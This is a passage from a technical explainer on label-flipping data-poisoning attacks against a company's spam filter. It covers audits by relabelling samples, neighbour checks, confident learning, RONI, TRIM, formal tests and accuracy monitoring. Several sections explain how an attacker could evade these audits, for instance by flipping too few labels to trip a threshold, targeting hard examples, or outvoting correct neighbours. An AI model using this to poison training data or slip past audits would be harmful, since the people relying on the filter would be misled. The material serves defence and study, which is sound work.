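In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the network is infinitely wide by encoding every parameter update in the training run as a constraint. The solver then maximises the total number of test errors, which is the goal of an availability attacker. The proof covers one random starting point and one order of the training data, so anyone who retrained with a different random seed would need a new proof.

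The test used 100 artificial training points, 40 test points and a linear model with nine input features. Within an hour, the solver could prove the worst case only for five flips or fewer. For six or more, it gave the damage from the best attack it had found by then and a proven maximum that no attack could exceed. Older certification methods that also follow ordinary training step by step gave a certified accuracy of 0% on the same problem, which guarantees nothing. The company's 50,000 emails are far too many for this method.

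## Relabelling a random sample: how many labels to check

For photographs and for all ten digits, the voting certificates covered flips of at most about 1% of the labels. A company that wants to know whether an attacker has changed more than that has to check the labels. Relabelling all 50,000 emails would cost at least as much as labelling them the first time, but a random sample is enough to estimate what share of the labels is wrong.

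### The procedure

The company first saves the labels in a copy that the attacker can't edit. It draws the sample only after that, because an attacker who saw the list earlier could restore exactly those labels. Every label has the same chance of selection. Trusted annotators label the sampled emails again without seeing the recorded labels, which might influence them. The company counts the disagreements and raises an alarm if there are more than ordinary errors would plausibly produce. It should fix the sample size and the alarm threshold in advance.

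Software that flags suspicious labels would find more errors per email checked. But Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, warn that samples chosen this way can give a biased error rate, and they recommend estimating the rate from a random sample.

### If every label was correct before the attack

With no ordinary errors and infallible auditors, a single disagreement proves that someone changed a label. The audit fails only if all n sampled labels happen to be unflipped. Each one is unflipped with probability 1 − η, so the power is 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ, and the sample size needed is

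n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − η).

For 90% power at a flip rate of 1%, this is −2.303/−0.01005 = 229.1, which rounds up to 230 labels. A flip rate of 5% takes 45 labels and a flip rate of 20% takes 11. Food inspectors use the same formula. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) lists 2,302 samples for finding a violation that affects 0.1% of products.

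The number of labels to check hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so 230 are enough for 50,000 emails or for 5 million. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) makes this point about elections, where some US states audit a fixed share of precincts, such as 1%. By its rule of thumb, a sample has a 95% chance of including a bad item if it would contain three on average. A 1% sample therefore has that chance only if at least 300 items are bad, which is 0.6% of the company's 50,000 labels but 6% of a set of 5,000.

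### Allowing for ordinary errors

The company's labels were 3% wrong before any attack, so a few disagreements prove nothing. If the attacker flips a fraction η of the labels without checking whether they are correct, a few of the flips undo existing mistakes:

disagreement rate = 0.97η + 0.03(1 − η) = 0.03 + 0.94η.

The formula is the same if the original labels are all correct and the auditors mislabel 3% of emails. An attacker who flips only correct labels raises the rate to 0.03 + η, which makes the attack slightly easier to detect.

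NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives a formula for detecting a rise from a known rate p₀ to a rate p₁:

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The number 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 1.282 sets the power at 90%. At a flip rate of 5%, p₁ is 7.7%, and the formula gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.1706 + 1.282 × 0.2666) / 0.047]² ≈ 175.

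The table adds the loss of accuracy that the two-for-one estimate predicts for flips concentrated on groups of similar emails.

| Flip rate η | Predicted loss, points | Labels to check, no ordinary errors | Labels to check, 3% ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 460 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 230 | 3,180 |
| 2% | 4 | 114 | 880 |
| 5% | 10 | 45 | 175 |
| 10% | 20 | 22 | 56 |
| 20% | 40 | 11 | 19 |

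The formula treats the number of disagreements as a smooth bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. With 19 labels, exact binomial probabilities give a false alarm rate of 11% for an alarm at two disagreements, and a power of only 82% for an alarm at three. The company needs 23 labels and an alarm at three disagreements to reach 90% power with a false alarm rate of 3%. For a flip rate of 5%, it needs 182 labels and an alarm at ten disagreements. The handbook's correction, which adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) labels, gives slightly larger samples of 24 and 197 labels.

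At low flip rates, p₁ is so close to p₀ that the numerator barely changes, while the denominator is 0.94η. The sample size is then roughly 0.28/η², so halving the flip rate quadruples the number of labels to check, whereas it would only double that number if there were no ordinary errors.

General damage therefore takes little checking to detect. An attacker must flip about 22.5% of the labels to make the filter no better than random guessing, and an audit of about twenty emails would usually reveal flipping at that rate. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), experts spent 67 seconds checking each image. At that pace, one person would need about three and a half hours to check 182 labels and 59 hours to check 3,180.

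Targeted attacks are much harder to find this way. Detecting FLIP's backdoor, with 2% of labels flipped, would take an audit of about 880 labels. *Poisoned Acoustics* flipped 48 labels, or 0.5% of the total. With 3% ordinary errors, an audit would need about 12,000 recordings to detect those flips, more than the dataset contained. An attacker might need 25 flips to make the spam filter misclassify one small group of emails. Even if the company relabelled everything, those 25 would be hidden among about 1,500 ordinary errors.

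The auditors can often stop early. If the alarm threshold is ten disagreements, they can stop at the tenth. At a flip rate of 20%, they would check about 46 emails on average instead of 182. Klie and colleagues studied sequential plans, which let auditors accept or reject a batch after any label. They tested a plan designed to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. On a collection of news sentences with 6.4% errors, it needed 92 labels on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. On film reviews with 2% errors, between the two limits, the better sequential plan still needed 462, compared with 682.

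### How common ordinary errors are

The number of labels to check depends largely on the ordinary error rate. Detecting a flip rate of 1% means checking about 750 labels if 0.5% were already wrong, 3,180 if 3% were, and 7,900 if 7% were. All three error rates are realistic for email. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people asked to classify messages, and estimate about 0.5% for a collection carefully labelled by researchers. The company's 3% is therefore at the low end for labels from users.

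Northcutt and colleagues made the best-known early survey of label errors, covering ten standard test sets of images, text and audio. Software used a model's predictions to flag implausible labels, and crowd workers checked all the flagged examples or, in the two largest sets, a sample of them. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick drawings. These figures mostly leave out errors that the software missed. Experts who checked random ImageNet photographs that the software had not flagged found 16% of the labels wrong, which raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

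Measurements from 2026 vary even more. People who had not helped build *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images, checked 144 images in each of its 444 classes and found 25 faulty images among 63,936, or 0.04%. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports serious class errors in about 1% to 4% of labels across several datasets. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), Larson and Leach and a team of student volunteers reviewed all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents and found about 10.5% wrong. People disagree far more often in preference data, where annotators choose the better of two answers from a language model.

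Part of the variation comes from different ideas of what counts as an error. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and the team had to revise its guidelines repeatedly as new borderline cases appeared. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one. The error rate was 11.1% by the newer relabelling and 15.7% by the earlier one, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. A company that measured its baseline by one standard and audited by the other could mistake the 4.6-point gap for a flip rate of about 5%.

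### Measuring the baseline

The company should therefore measure its ordinary error rate with the same auditors and written criteria that it will use in the audit. It needs a batch of emails that were labelled in the normal way but out of the attacker's reach, perhaps from before outside contractors had access. Labels that staff wrote with special care would make the baseline too low, even though they would be safe from the attacker.

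Checking a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Klie and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate is 5%, checking 100 labels gives a margin of error of about 4 points, and checking 200 gives 2.75 points. The sample sizes in the table assume that the company knows the baseline exactly. If it estimates the baseline from a sample as large as the audit, each sample must contain about 390 labels to detect a flip rate of 5%, and about 6,500 to detect 1%.

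Even a careful estimate of the ordinary error rate can go out of date. If new annotators or a new kind of email raise the rate from 3% to 4%, an audit of 3,180 labels will raise a false alarm more than nine times in ten. Checking more labels makes the false alarm more likely, because the error rate really has risen, though without an attack. Larson and Leach's results suggest that a change in review method alone can also change the measured rate. An earlier sample of 16,000 training documents gave an error rate of 9.8%, while the full review of the training documents gave 10.45%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category notice more borderline documents.

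The opposite danger is a baseline that already includes the attack. If the attacker had flipped 1% of the labels in the batch used to measure the baseline, the company would record a normal rate of 3.9%, and continued flipping at 1% would look normal too. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, describes the same weakness in election audits. In New Hampshire, machine counts and hand recounts typically differed by 0.5% to 1.0%, so tampering of about that size might pass as normal. An attacker who knows the audit's threshold can flip few enough labels to stay below it.

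An alarm doesn't prove an attack either. In the data behind *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), an accidental fault in preparing a training set had mislabelled a third of the texts (10,847 of 32,574). Errors in one direction don't prove intent, although one-sided flips are an effective attack. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), reviewers checked 300 medical reports labelled as reportable to a cancer registry and 300 labelled as not reportable, and changed 62 labels in the first group and one in the second. After an alarm, the company should check whether the wrong labels share an annotator, an account or a date.

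A company with no usable baseline can set a limit on wrong labels from any cause, such as 5%, and reject batches that exceed it. This limits the number of flips in the batches the company accepts, but it can't be used to determine whether someone tampered with the data.

### What auditors miss

If the company sends the sampled emails back to the contractor who flipped their labels, the contractor can give them the same wrong labels again. The people who relabel the sample therefore need to be people the attacker can't influence, working on a system the attacker can't change.

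Honest auditors can also repeat the original annotators' mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz's data include 80,476 emails with labels from two volunteers each. Both volunteers were wrong on 1.8% of the emails, but this would have been about 0.5% if their mistakes had been independent. If the second volunteer had been auditing the first, the audit would have missed about a quarter of the wrong labels. Guo had a similar problem when one annotator checked part of an image benchmark without seeing its labels. Guo calculated an error rate of 41% from the annotator's answers, but estimated 57% after correcting for errors the annotator missed.

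If auditors overlook a quarter of the flips, the sample has to be almost 80% larger to keep the same power. A quality-control standard from ASTM (2023) accounts for inspectors' mistakes only where the error rate is reliably known. The company can measure its auditors' error rate by mixing some emails with verified labels into the audit.

Auditors are likely to miss more flips if the attacker chooses difficult examples. Northcutt and colleagues' experts at first agreed on only 77% of the images and had to settle the others together. Ordinary labelling errors are also more common among difficult examples, which makes flips harder to detect. Guo found that 61% of the labels were wrong among ImageNet images that 66 classifiers had all missed, compared with 11.1% overall. In Larson and Leach's collection, 31.3% of the documents labelled as letters were mislabelled, many because memos look similar,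 compared with only 1.5% of those labelled as résumés. Auditors would need to check roughly 1,600 letters to detect a flip rate of 5%, but only about 110 résumés.

### Sampling each group separately

A random sample can also miss a small group of emails. If the attacker flips 25 labels on one sender's newsletters, an audit of 182 emails has about a 9% chance of including any of them, and one wrong label would not stand out. Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the dataset into groups and drawing a random sample from each.

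Grouping by annotator is especially useful against an attacker who can change only some of the labels, such as the contractor who labels a fifth of the emails and flips a quarter of those labels. A simple random audit needs 182 labels to detect this. If five contractors share the work equally, the company could instead check 24 labels from each, 120 in total, and raise an alarm if any contractor has at least four disagreements. This would detect the dishonest contractor 91% of the time, with an overall false alarm rate below 3%, and show whose labels to investigate.

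The company can still estimate the overall error rate from such samples by weighting each group by its share of the dataset. If group h holds a share W_h of the labels and the auditors find a disagreement rate of d_h in it, the estimate is

overall disagreement rate = Σ W_h d_h.

Without the weights, small groups would count for too much.

Grouping by class needs more care, because the company only knows the recorded classes. In *Poisoned Acoustics* the attack relabelled trucks as cars, so the flips were in the car class, where they made up less than 1% of the labels. A sample of recordings labelled "truck" would contain none of them. Grouping by recorded class works better for flips into a rare class than for flips out of one.

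Auditors can avoid this problem by grouping examples by something the attacker can't change, such as the source of each recording or the class predicted by a model trained on trusted labels. About a quarter of the real trucks had flipped labels. If the auditors could pick out the trucks this way, and the ordinary error rate were 3%, checking 20 of them and raising an alarm at three or more disagreements would detect the attack about 95% of the time.

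Each extra group adds work and another chance of a false alarm. With 100 groups and a false alarm rate of 5% in each, the company would expect five false alarms per audit. It can raise the threshold for each group, but then each group needs a larger sample. Checking 20 emails from each of 1,000 senders would mean relabelling 20,000 emails, or 40% of the dataset. The company therefore has to limit separate samples to the groups where an error would do the most harm, and to the annotators and sources it trusts least.

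## Finding and removing flipped labels automatically

To detect a flip rate of 1%, trusted annotators would have to relabel about 3,180 emails. Software can examine all 50,000 labels, which almost eliminates sampling error. If a check normally flags 3% of labels, chance moves that figure by only about 0.1 percentage points between batches of this size, so a rise to 4% would be obvious. But software has to infer the correct labels from the other labels, which the attacker may also have changed, or from assumptions about the data.

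### Counting the labels in each class

The simplest check compares the share of emails labelled spam with the share the company expects. Suppose an attacker relabels 500 of 50,000 emails from spam to legitimate, a flip rate of 1%. The share labelled spam falls from 50% to 49%. The standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is √(0.5 × 0.5/50,000), or 0.22 percentage points, so the fall is about 4.5 standard errors. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect it more than 99% of the time.

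This works only if the company knows the true share. If it estimates the share from 1,000 trusted emails, the standard error rises to about 1.6 points, and a one-point fall no longer stands out. A large spam campaign could also move the true share by more than a point.

Counting the labels in each class can't detect flips that cancel out. An attacker who relabels 2,500 spam emails as legitimate and 2,500 legitimate ones as spam flips 10% of the labels but leaves the spam share at 50%.

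### Comparing annotators

A company that records who supplied each label can compare contractors without any trusted labels by giving two of them some of the same emails and counting disagreements. If honest contractors each mislabel 3% of emails independently, two of them disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% of the emails they share. A contractor who also flips a random quarter of their labels disagrees with an honest one on about 28%. A hundred shared emails would usually be enough to reveal the difference, whichever direction the flips go.

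The comparison misses flips that someone makes later in the stored data, because those are spread across all the contractors. It also fails if the attacker controls most of the accounts, since the honest contractors then look unusual. Contractors shouldn't know which emails they share, or a dishonest one could flip labels only on the emails that nobody else labels.

### Comparing each label with its neighbours

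Many checks assume that similar examples belong to the same class. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) formalizes this assumption by stating that an example and its k nearest neighbours all have the same true class with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. The check calculates the share of neighbours whose recorded label differs from the example's. A common rule flags the example if that share is more than half.

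Suppose a dataset contains 21 near-identical newsletters, all legitimate, and k is 20, so each newsletter's neighbours are the other 20. If the attacker flips the labels of *f* of them, each flipped label disagrees with (21 − *f*)/20 of its neighbours' labels, and each honest label disagrees with *f*/20.

| Newsletters flipped | Disagreement for a flipped label | Disagreement for an honest label | Labels flagged |
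|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | The flip |
| 5 | 80% | 25% | All 5 flips |
| 10 | 55% | 50% | All 10 flips |
| 11 | 50% | 55% | All 10 honest labels |
| 14 | 35% | 70% | All 7 honest labels |

A single flipped label stands out when its twenty neighbours are labelled correctly. Once the attacker has flipped the labels of 14 newsletters, the correct labels look wrong instead. Deleting the newsletters with flagged labels would then leave only the 14 flipped ones, all labelled spam.

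The check fails at the same point as a learner that follows the local majority, because both rely on the majority of nearby labels. For such a learner, it removes the harmless flips and leaves the harmful ones. It is more useful for models that scattered flips can damage, such as linear classifiers and networks that memorise. If an attacker flips a random 20% of the labels in a region where every email has the same true class, the check with k = 20 finds 99.7% of the flips and flags fewer than one in 1,000 unflipped labels.

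A larger k helps the check catch small clusters of flipped labels. If each newsletter had 60 neighbours, including 40 other legitimate emails, each of the 14 flipped labels would differ from the labels of 47 neighbours, and the check would flag it. But the check would also flag correct labels in any small group whose labels differ from those around it, such as the first examples of a new scam.

### Relabelling by majority

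Paudice and colleagues used neighbours to correct flipped labels as well as find them. Their defence gives each training example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours if that label's share reaches a chosen threshold of at least 50%. They tested it on a linear classifier against their own attack, which more than doubled the error on every dataset by flipping a selected 20% of the labels. After relabelling, the error was close to its clean level on the tumour data and emails and only slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, the defence raised the error slightly, possibly because it changed some correct labels.

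Paudice and colleagues expected an aggressive attack to flip examples far from the boundary, where most neighbours still have the correct label. They simulated an attacker that didn't try to avoid detection, and they left more cautious attackers to future work. A larger k worked better with many flips, and a smaller k worked better with few or none. A higher threshold changed fewer labels and gave less protection.

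The test also favoured the defence, because the researchers chose k using 100 examples with trusted labels, as many examples as the whole training set contained. A company with as many trusted labels as untrusted ones could train on the trusted ones alone.

### Class averages and confident learning

Another check converts each example into numerical features, averages the features for each recorded label, and flags examples that are closer to another class's average than to their own. Fourteen flipped newsletters hardly change an average over 25,000 emails, so this check can find clusters of flipped examples that outvote their correctly labelled neighbours. It also tolerates random flips well. Flipping a random share η of each of two classes multiplies the difference between their averages by 1 − 2η but keeps its direction, so the ranking of examples from most to least suspicious stays the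 same.

The check works badly when one class contains very different kinds of examples. Legitimate mail, for instance, may be mostly personal correspondence and invoices but also include newsletters. Newsletters resemble advertising, so a correctly labelled one may be closer to the spam average than to the average of legitimate mail.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) compares each label with a model's predictions. The method splits the data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others, so no label is checked by a model trained on it. Each class has its own threshold, which is the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. If the thresholds are 90% for spam and 80% for legitimate mail, an email labelled spam counts as probably mislabelled when the model gives "legitimate" a probability of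 at least 80%. The thresholds are separate because a model may be more confident about one class than the other.

Counting these cases for every pair of classes shows which labels the errors replaced. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 photographs of missiles carried the broader label "projectile". One-sided flips would also produce far more errors in one direction than the other.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the true class. Random flips satisfy this assumption, even when they all go from one class to the other, but flips of examples an attacker has selected don't. If an attacker relabels most of the newsletters as spam, models trained on the other parts of the data also learn that newsletters are spam, and their predictions agree with the flipped labels.

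### Removing examples that hurt the model

A more direct approach is to test whether each example makes the model worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues called this Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They trained one filter on 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email being tested, then compared the two filters on 50 other emails. They repeated this with five random samples and rejected the email if it clearly increased the number of mistakes.

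RONI identified every attack email in the main test and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails. However, each attack email contained a large collection of words that also occur in legitimate mail, so adding just one made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam email. RONI failed against attacks on one specific future email because the damage didn't appear in the emails used for testing.

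A flipped label on an ordinary email usually has much less influence. One flip among the newsletters changes nothing, so testing the flips one at a time would show no harm. RONI would also need about 250,000 small training runs for 50,000 emails, which is practical for a simple filter but not for a large network.

Other defences train on all the data and delete the examples the model fits worst. Jagielski and colleagues tested one called TRIM, which repeats these steps several times. In an illustration with artificial data, they added 30 mislabelled points to a group of 20 correct ones. The model learned the wrong label for the group, so TRIM deleted correct points and made the damage worse.

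On a collection of face photographs, TRIM eliminated a 48-point loss of accuracy in one subgroup. In another, the loss rose from 24 points to 26, even though the researchers had given TRIM the exact number of poisoned examples. They suggested that carefully annotated validation data might expose such attacks. Deliberately chosen label flips create a similar problem for TRIM if the model fits them well, as Chang and colleagues' network did.

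### Features the attacker cannot influence

Checks based on similarity commonly measure it with the features that a network computes after training on the suspect data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that the best-known neighbour check of this kind, Deep k-NN, offers no advantage when an attacker has manipulated the labels. Dey and Islam found that the main problem is the features, not the comparison with neighbours.

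They used the FLIP backdoor attack to flip 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels. They applied the same neighbour check to the same labels, changing only where the features came from. They scored the check by AUROC, which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one.

When the attack relabelled dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546, little better than guessing, on features from the network trained on the tampered labels. On features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, it scored 0.967. When Dey and Islam trained the first network on clean labels instead, the check scored 0.995 on its features. The low score therefore came from training on the flipped labels, not from the network's design. That training had moved the mislabelled dogs' features towards those of cats until their labels looked normal.

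The network's own loss on each label detected flipped labels somewhat better than its features did, with an AUROC of 0.757, but was still of little practical use. Deleting the images with the highest loss first would have removed 29,393 correctly labelled images before finding 90% of the flips. A check based on class averages of DINOv2 features would have removed 2,082.

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network. They compared the class-average method with SPECTRE, a defence recommended by Jha and colleagues that uses the tampered network's features to identify unusual images.

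| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

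SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the check on class averages deleted about 6% of the images and gave better results in both cases. The check was also faster, because computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as one training run, and SPECTRE needs a complete training run first.

The check did not completely remove the dog-to-cat attack. The network still mistook 24.3% of dogs carrying the trigger for cats, compared with about 6% for a network trained on clean labels. About a quarter of the attack also survived in two other pairs of similar classes. Dogs and cats overlap even in DINOv2's features. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs that an attacker could relabel as cats without the new label disagreeing with those of most neighbours, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer in this way.

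Better detection scores didn't always lead to a safer model. In the dog-to-cat attack, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than class averages (0.959 versus 0.951). But after the same number of images were deleted with each method, the retrained network still followed the trigger 67.3% of the time with confident learning and 25.7% with class averages. AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but the defender deletes only the most suspicious 5% or so, and confident learning had fewer real flips among those.

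The study covered one image collection, one type of network and one trigger that worked reliably. DINOv2 also suits this collection unusually well, since assigning each image the label of its neighbours gives 96.3% accuracy. Its features might separate medical scans or photographs of factory parts much less clearly.

FLIP is a targeted attack, but two of the lessons should also apply to availability attacks. A defender should compare labels using features that weren't learned from those labels. This probably matters more at higher flip rates, which distort the trained features further. The spam company could get such features from a language model trained on other text. The defender should also judge a check by the retrained model, but by its overall accuracy instead of a trigger's success.

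The deletion figures don't apply to availability attacks. The dog-to-cat attack flipped about 28% of the dog labels, so most dogs were still labelled correctly. If an availability attacker flips more than half the labels in a region, the neighbour check fails however good the features are. But an incomplete clean-up reduces general damage more than it weakens a backdoor. FLIP's trigger still worked most of the time with only a third as many flips. If the company removed three quarters of 2,500 flips, the two-for-one estimate of the possible loss would fall from 10 points to about 2.5.

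### Formal tests

Some statistical tests are narrower in scope but have a known false alarm rate. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, tested whether the flip rate is the same in both classes. This matters because random flips at equal rates usually leave the better answer unchanged, while one-sided flips can reverse it.

The test needs examples so ambiguous that an expert would consider both classes equally likely. Suppose someone has relabelled a share α of the spam and a share β of the legitimate mail. Among the ambiguous emails, the probability of a recorded "spam" label is then

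(1 − α + β)/2.

This is 50% if α and β are equal, and 30% if α is 40% and β is zero. The test fits a logistic regression to the recorded labels and raises an alarm if the regression's prediction for the ambiguous emails differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. Unlike counting the labels in each class, the test doesn't require knowing the true share of spam.

On artificial data with 500 to 5,000 training examples, the test's power rose with the amount of data, the gap between the two flip rates and the number of ambiguous examples. False alarms became more common when those examples were only roughly ambiguous, but using more examples reduced them. The method assumes that logistic regression describes the data correctly. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) tests the same hypothesis with a more flexible model.

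Neither test can detect random flips at equal rates across classes, however many there are, because both tests treat equal rates as normal. Flips chosen for their effect on the model also violate the assumption that the flip rate depends only on the class. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest that using examples with other known probabilities, such as 20% or 70%, might extend the test to flips that depend on the input, but they didn't develop the idea.

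Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* why a general test for random flips is impossible. It would have to estimate the flip probability for every possible input, but no input appears twice. They instead test whether a learned classifier is close to the best linear one for the recorded labels, as it would be if the flips were random.

Suppose a linear filter disagrees with 20% of the recorded labels, and a rival filter gives a different answer from the first on 10% of emails. If the disagreements come from random flips, the rival should change the answer on about 10% of them, or 2% of all emails. It would then match the labels on that 2%, where the first filter didn't, but miss them on another 8%, where the first filter did, so it would be worse. If the disagreements are concentrated where the two filters differ, the rival could be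 better. The test checks that no linear rival can have such an advantage, without trying each one. If the check fails, it does not return a classifier.

Goel and colleagues proved that this takes a manageable amount of computing when the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and each label's flip probability, which may vary between inputs, stays below one half by a fixed margin. If the flip probability can reach one half, the computing time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Certain deliberately constructed labels are then practically indistinguishable from coin tosses.

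Passing the test doesn't show that the data is free of tampering. The test compares the classifier with the recorded labels, so if an attacker flips labels to follow a new straight boundary, the classifier could pass even though it misclassifies real email. Real email also doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the result is more useful for understanding what a test can achieve than as a check the company could run.

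### Deleting, relabelling or discarding

Once a check has flagged some labels, the company can delete those examples, relabel them or discard a larger part of the dataset. Relabelling preserves more data, but it makes a correct label wrong whenever the check flagged that label by mistake. With two classes, relabelling every flagged example reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of those examples were mislabelled.

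The truck-to-deer attack flipped only 1,500 of the 50,000 labels, so at least 1,481 of the 2,981 deleted images had labels that the attack hadn't touched. Relabelling all the deleted images automatically would have corrected at most 1,500 labels and spoiled almost as many. Deletion worked because the network could do without some correct examples. Paudice and colleagues had only 100 training examples, so they had more reason to relabel. Neither study compared the two responses. The company could also ask people it trusts to relabel the flagged emails, which would be more accurate but would take staff time.

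Deleting flipped examples can leave the classes unbalanced. Suppose an attacker relabels 40% of the spam as legitimate, and the company finds and deletes every flip. It keeps all 25,000 legitimate emails but only 15,000 spam emails. A filter that follows the remaining labels flags an email only if its true spam probability exceeds 62.5%, which is better than the 83.3% before the clean-up but still above 50%. Confident learning corrects for this by giving more weight to the remaining examples in a class that lost some, so each spam email here would count 1.67 times.

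If the flips come from one contractor, the company can discard all of that contractor's labels without deciding which are wrong. Losing a fifth of the dataset leaves 40,000 emails with the ordinary error rate of 3%, which may be enough to train the filter. Discarding the labels works badly if the contractor labelled all the email from certain senders, because the filter would have no examples from them. Trusted annotators would have to relabel at least some of those emails.

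The company can choose between these options by retraining the filter on each version of the data and comparing accuracy on trusted labels. It should include the original data, in case cleaning lowers accuracy, and test on trusted emails that it didn't use to choose settings such as k. Han and colleagues describe three goals for a defence against targeted attacks: stopping the attack, keeping accuracy high and discarding little data. In an availability attack the first two are the same, and discarding data matters mainly if it lowers accuracy. If no version is accurate enough, or if nobody can tell which half of an evenly split group is labelled correctly, the company needs new labels from a source the attacker can't reach.

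## Watching accuracy on trusted test data

Flipped labels can pass a neighbour check if they outnumber the correct labels around them. But NIST notes that an availability attack, which targets a model's overall performance, usually shows up in standard performance metrics, because it succeeds only by lowering them. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) says that earlier poisoning attacks caused visible anomalies on validation data (examples held back from training) while developers still had time to respond.

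### How small a drop a test can detect

Suppose the company keeps 2,000 emails with trusted labels and never trains on them. A filter with a true accuracy of 95% makes about 100 mistakes on this test. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/2,000), or 0.49 percentage points, which is about ten mistakes. If true accuracy falls to 90%, the filter makes about 200 mistakes. The increase is about ten standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

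To detect smaller drops, the company needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A threshold of 117 mistakes gives a false alarm rate of about 5%. The table shows the test's power to detect each drop and the lowest flip rate that could cause it under the two-for-one estimate.

| True drop, points | Flip rate η | Power with 2,000 test emails | Test emails for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 26% | 16,900 |
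| 1 | 0.5% | 63% | 4,400 |
| 2 | 1% | 98% | 1,180 |
| 5 | 2.5% | over 99.9% | 220 |

A random audit needs about 3,180 labels to detect a flip rate of 1%. The accuracy test needs fewer if those flips lower accuracy as much as they can, and the company can reuse the test emails for every new filter. But if the flips are random and accuracy hardly changes, only the audit will find them.

*evalci* (2026), which presents software for power calculations, cites an earlier finding that standard-size language test sets are often too small to reliably detect differences that papers report as significant.

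### Why the attacker must not reach the test labels

Developers often create a test set by splitting their dataset at random. If an attacker has already flipped 20% of the labels, about 20% of the test labels are wrong too. The filter's score on them then depends on where the flips fall. (The following figures leave out ordinary label errors.)

If 20% of the labels used for scoring are flipped at random, a filter that stays 95% accurate scores only 77%, as Diochnos's formula predicts (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). The low score is evidence of tampering, even though the filter is undamaged.

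Now suppose the attacker flips every label in a region that holds 20% of the emails, and the filter learns the flipped labels there as well as it learns the correct ones elsewhere. It matches 95% of the test labels, so nothing looks wrong. Its true accuracy is 95% outside the region and 5% inside it:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%.

An attacker can do still more damage by flipping slightly over half the labels in a region twice as large, which holds 40% of email. A filter that follows the majority label there is wrong on most of that email but matches only about half of the region's labels.

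| Where the flips fall | Score on the tampered test set | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95% | 95% |
| At random | 77% | 95% |
| On every label in 20% of the email | 95% | 77% |
| On just over half the labels in 40% of the email | 77% | 59% |

A filter that scores 77% on the tampered test set could therefore be undamaged, or it could be misclassifying two emails in five.

Tampered test labels can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved that the model with the best score on flipped labels is guaranteed to be the best on correct ones only if flips are equally likely for every example and every wrong label, and rare enough that the most likely label stays the same. They tested decision trees on data in which 42% of labels had been flipped, always from a given class to the same wrong class. The tree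 with the best score on those labels was 18% less accurate than the best available. Neural networks did much better, and in 93% of the settings tested, using flipped labels to decide when to stop training worked about as well as using clean ones. This was no longer true once the flips made a wrong label the most likely one, which is what an attacker does in a region of the data.

As a further check, the company can test each filter on trusted emails and on a held-back part of the training data, then compare the two scores. The scores differ by 18 points in all three attacks in the table. The company's 3% of ordinary errors would produce a gap of only 2.7 points, though the gap could also grow if the two sets contained different kinds of email.

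### Variation between training runs

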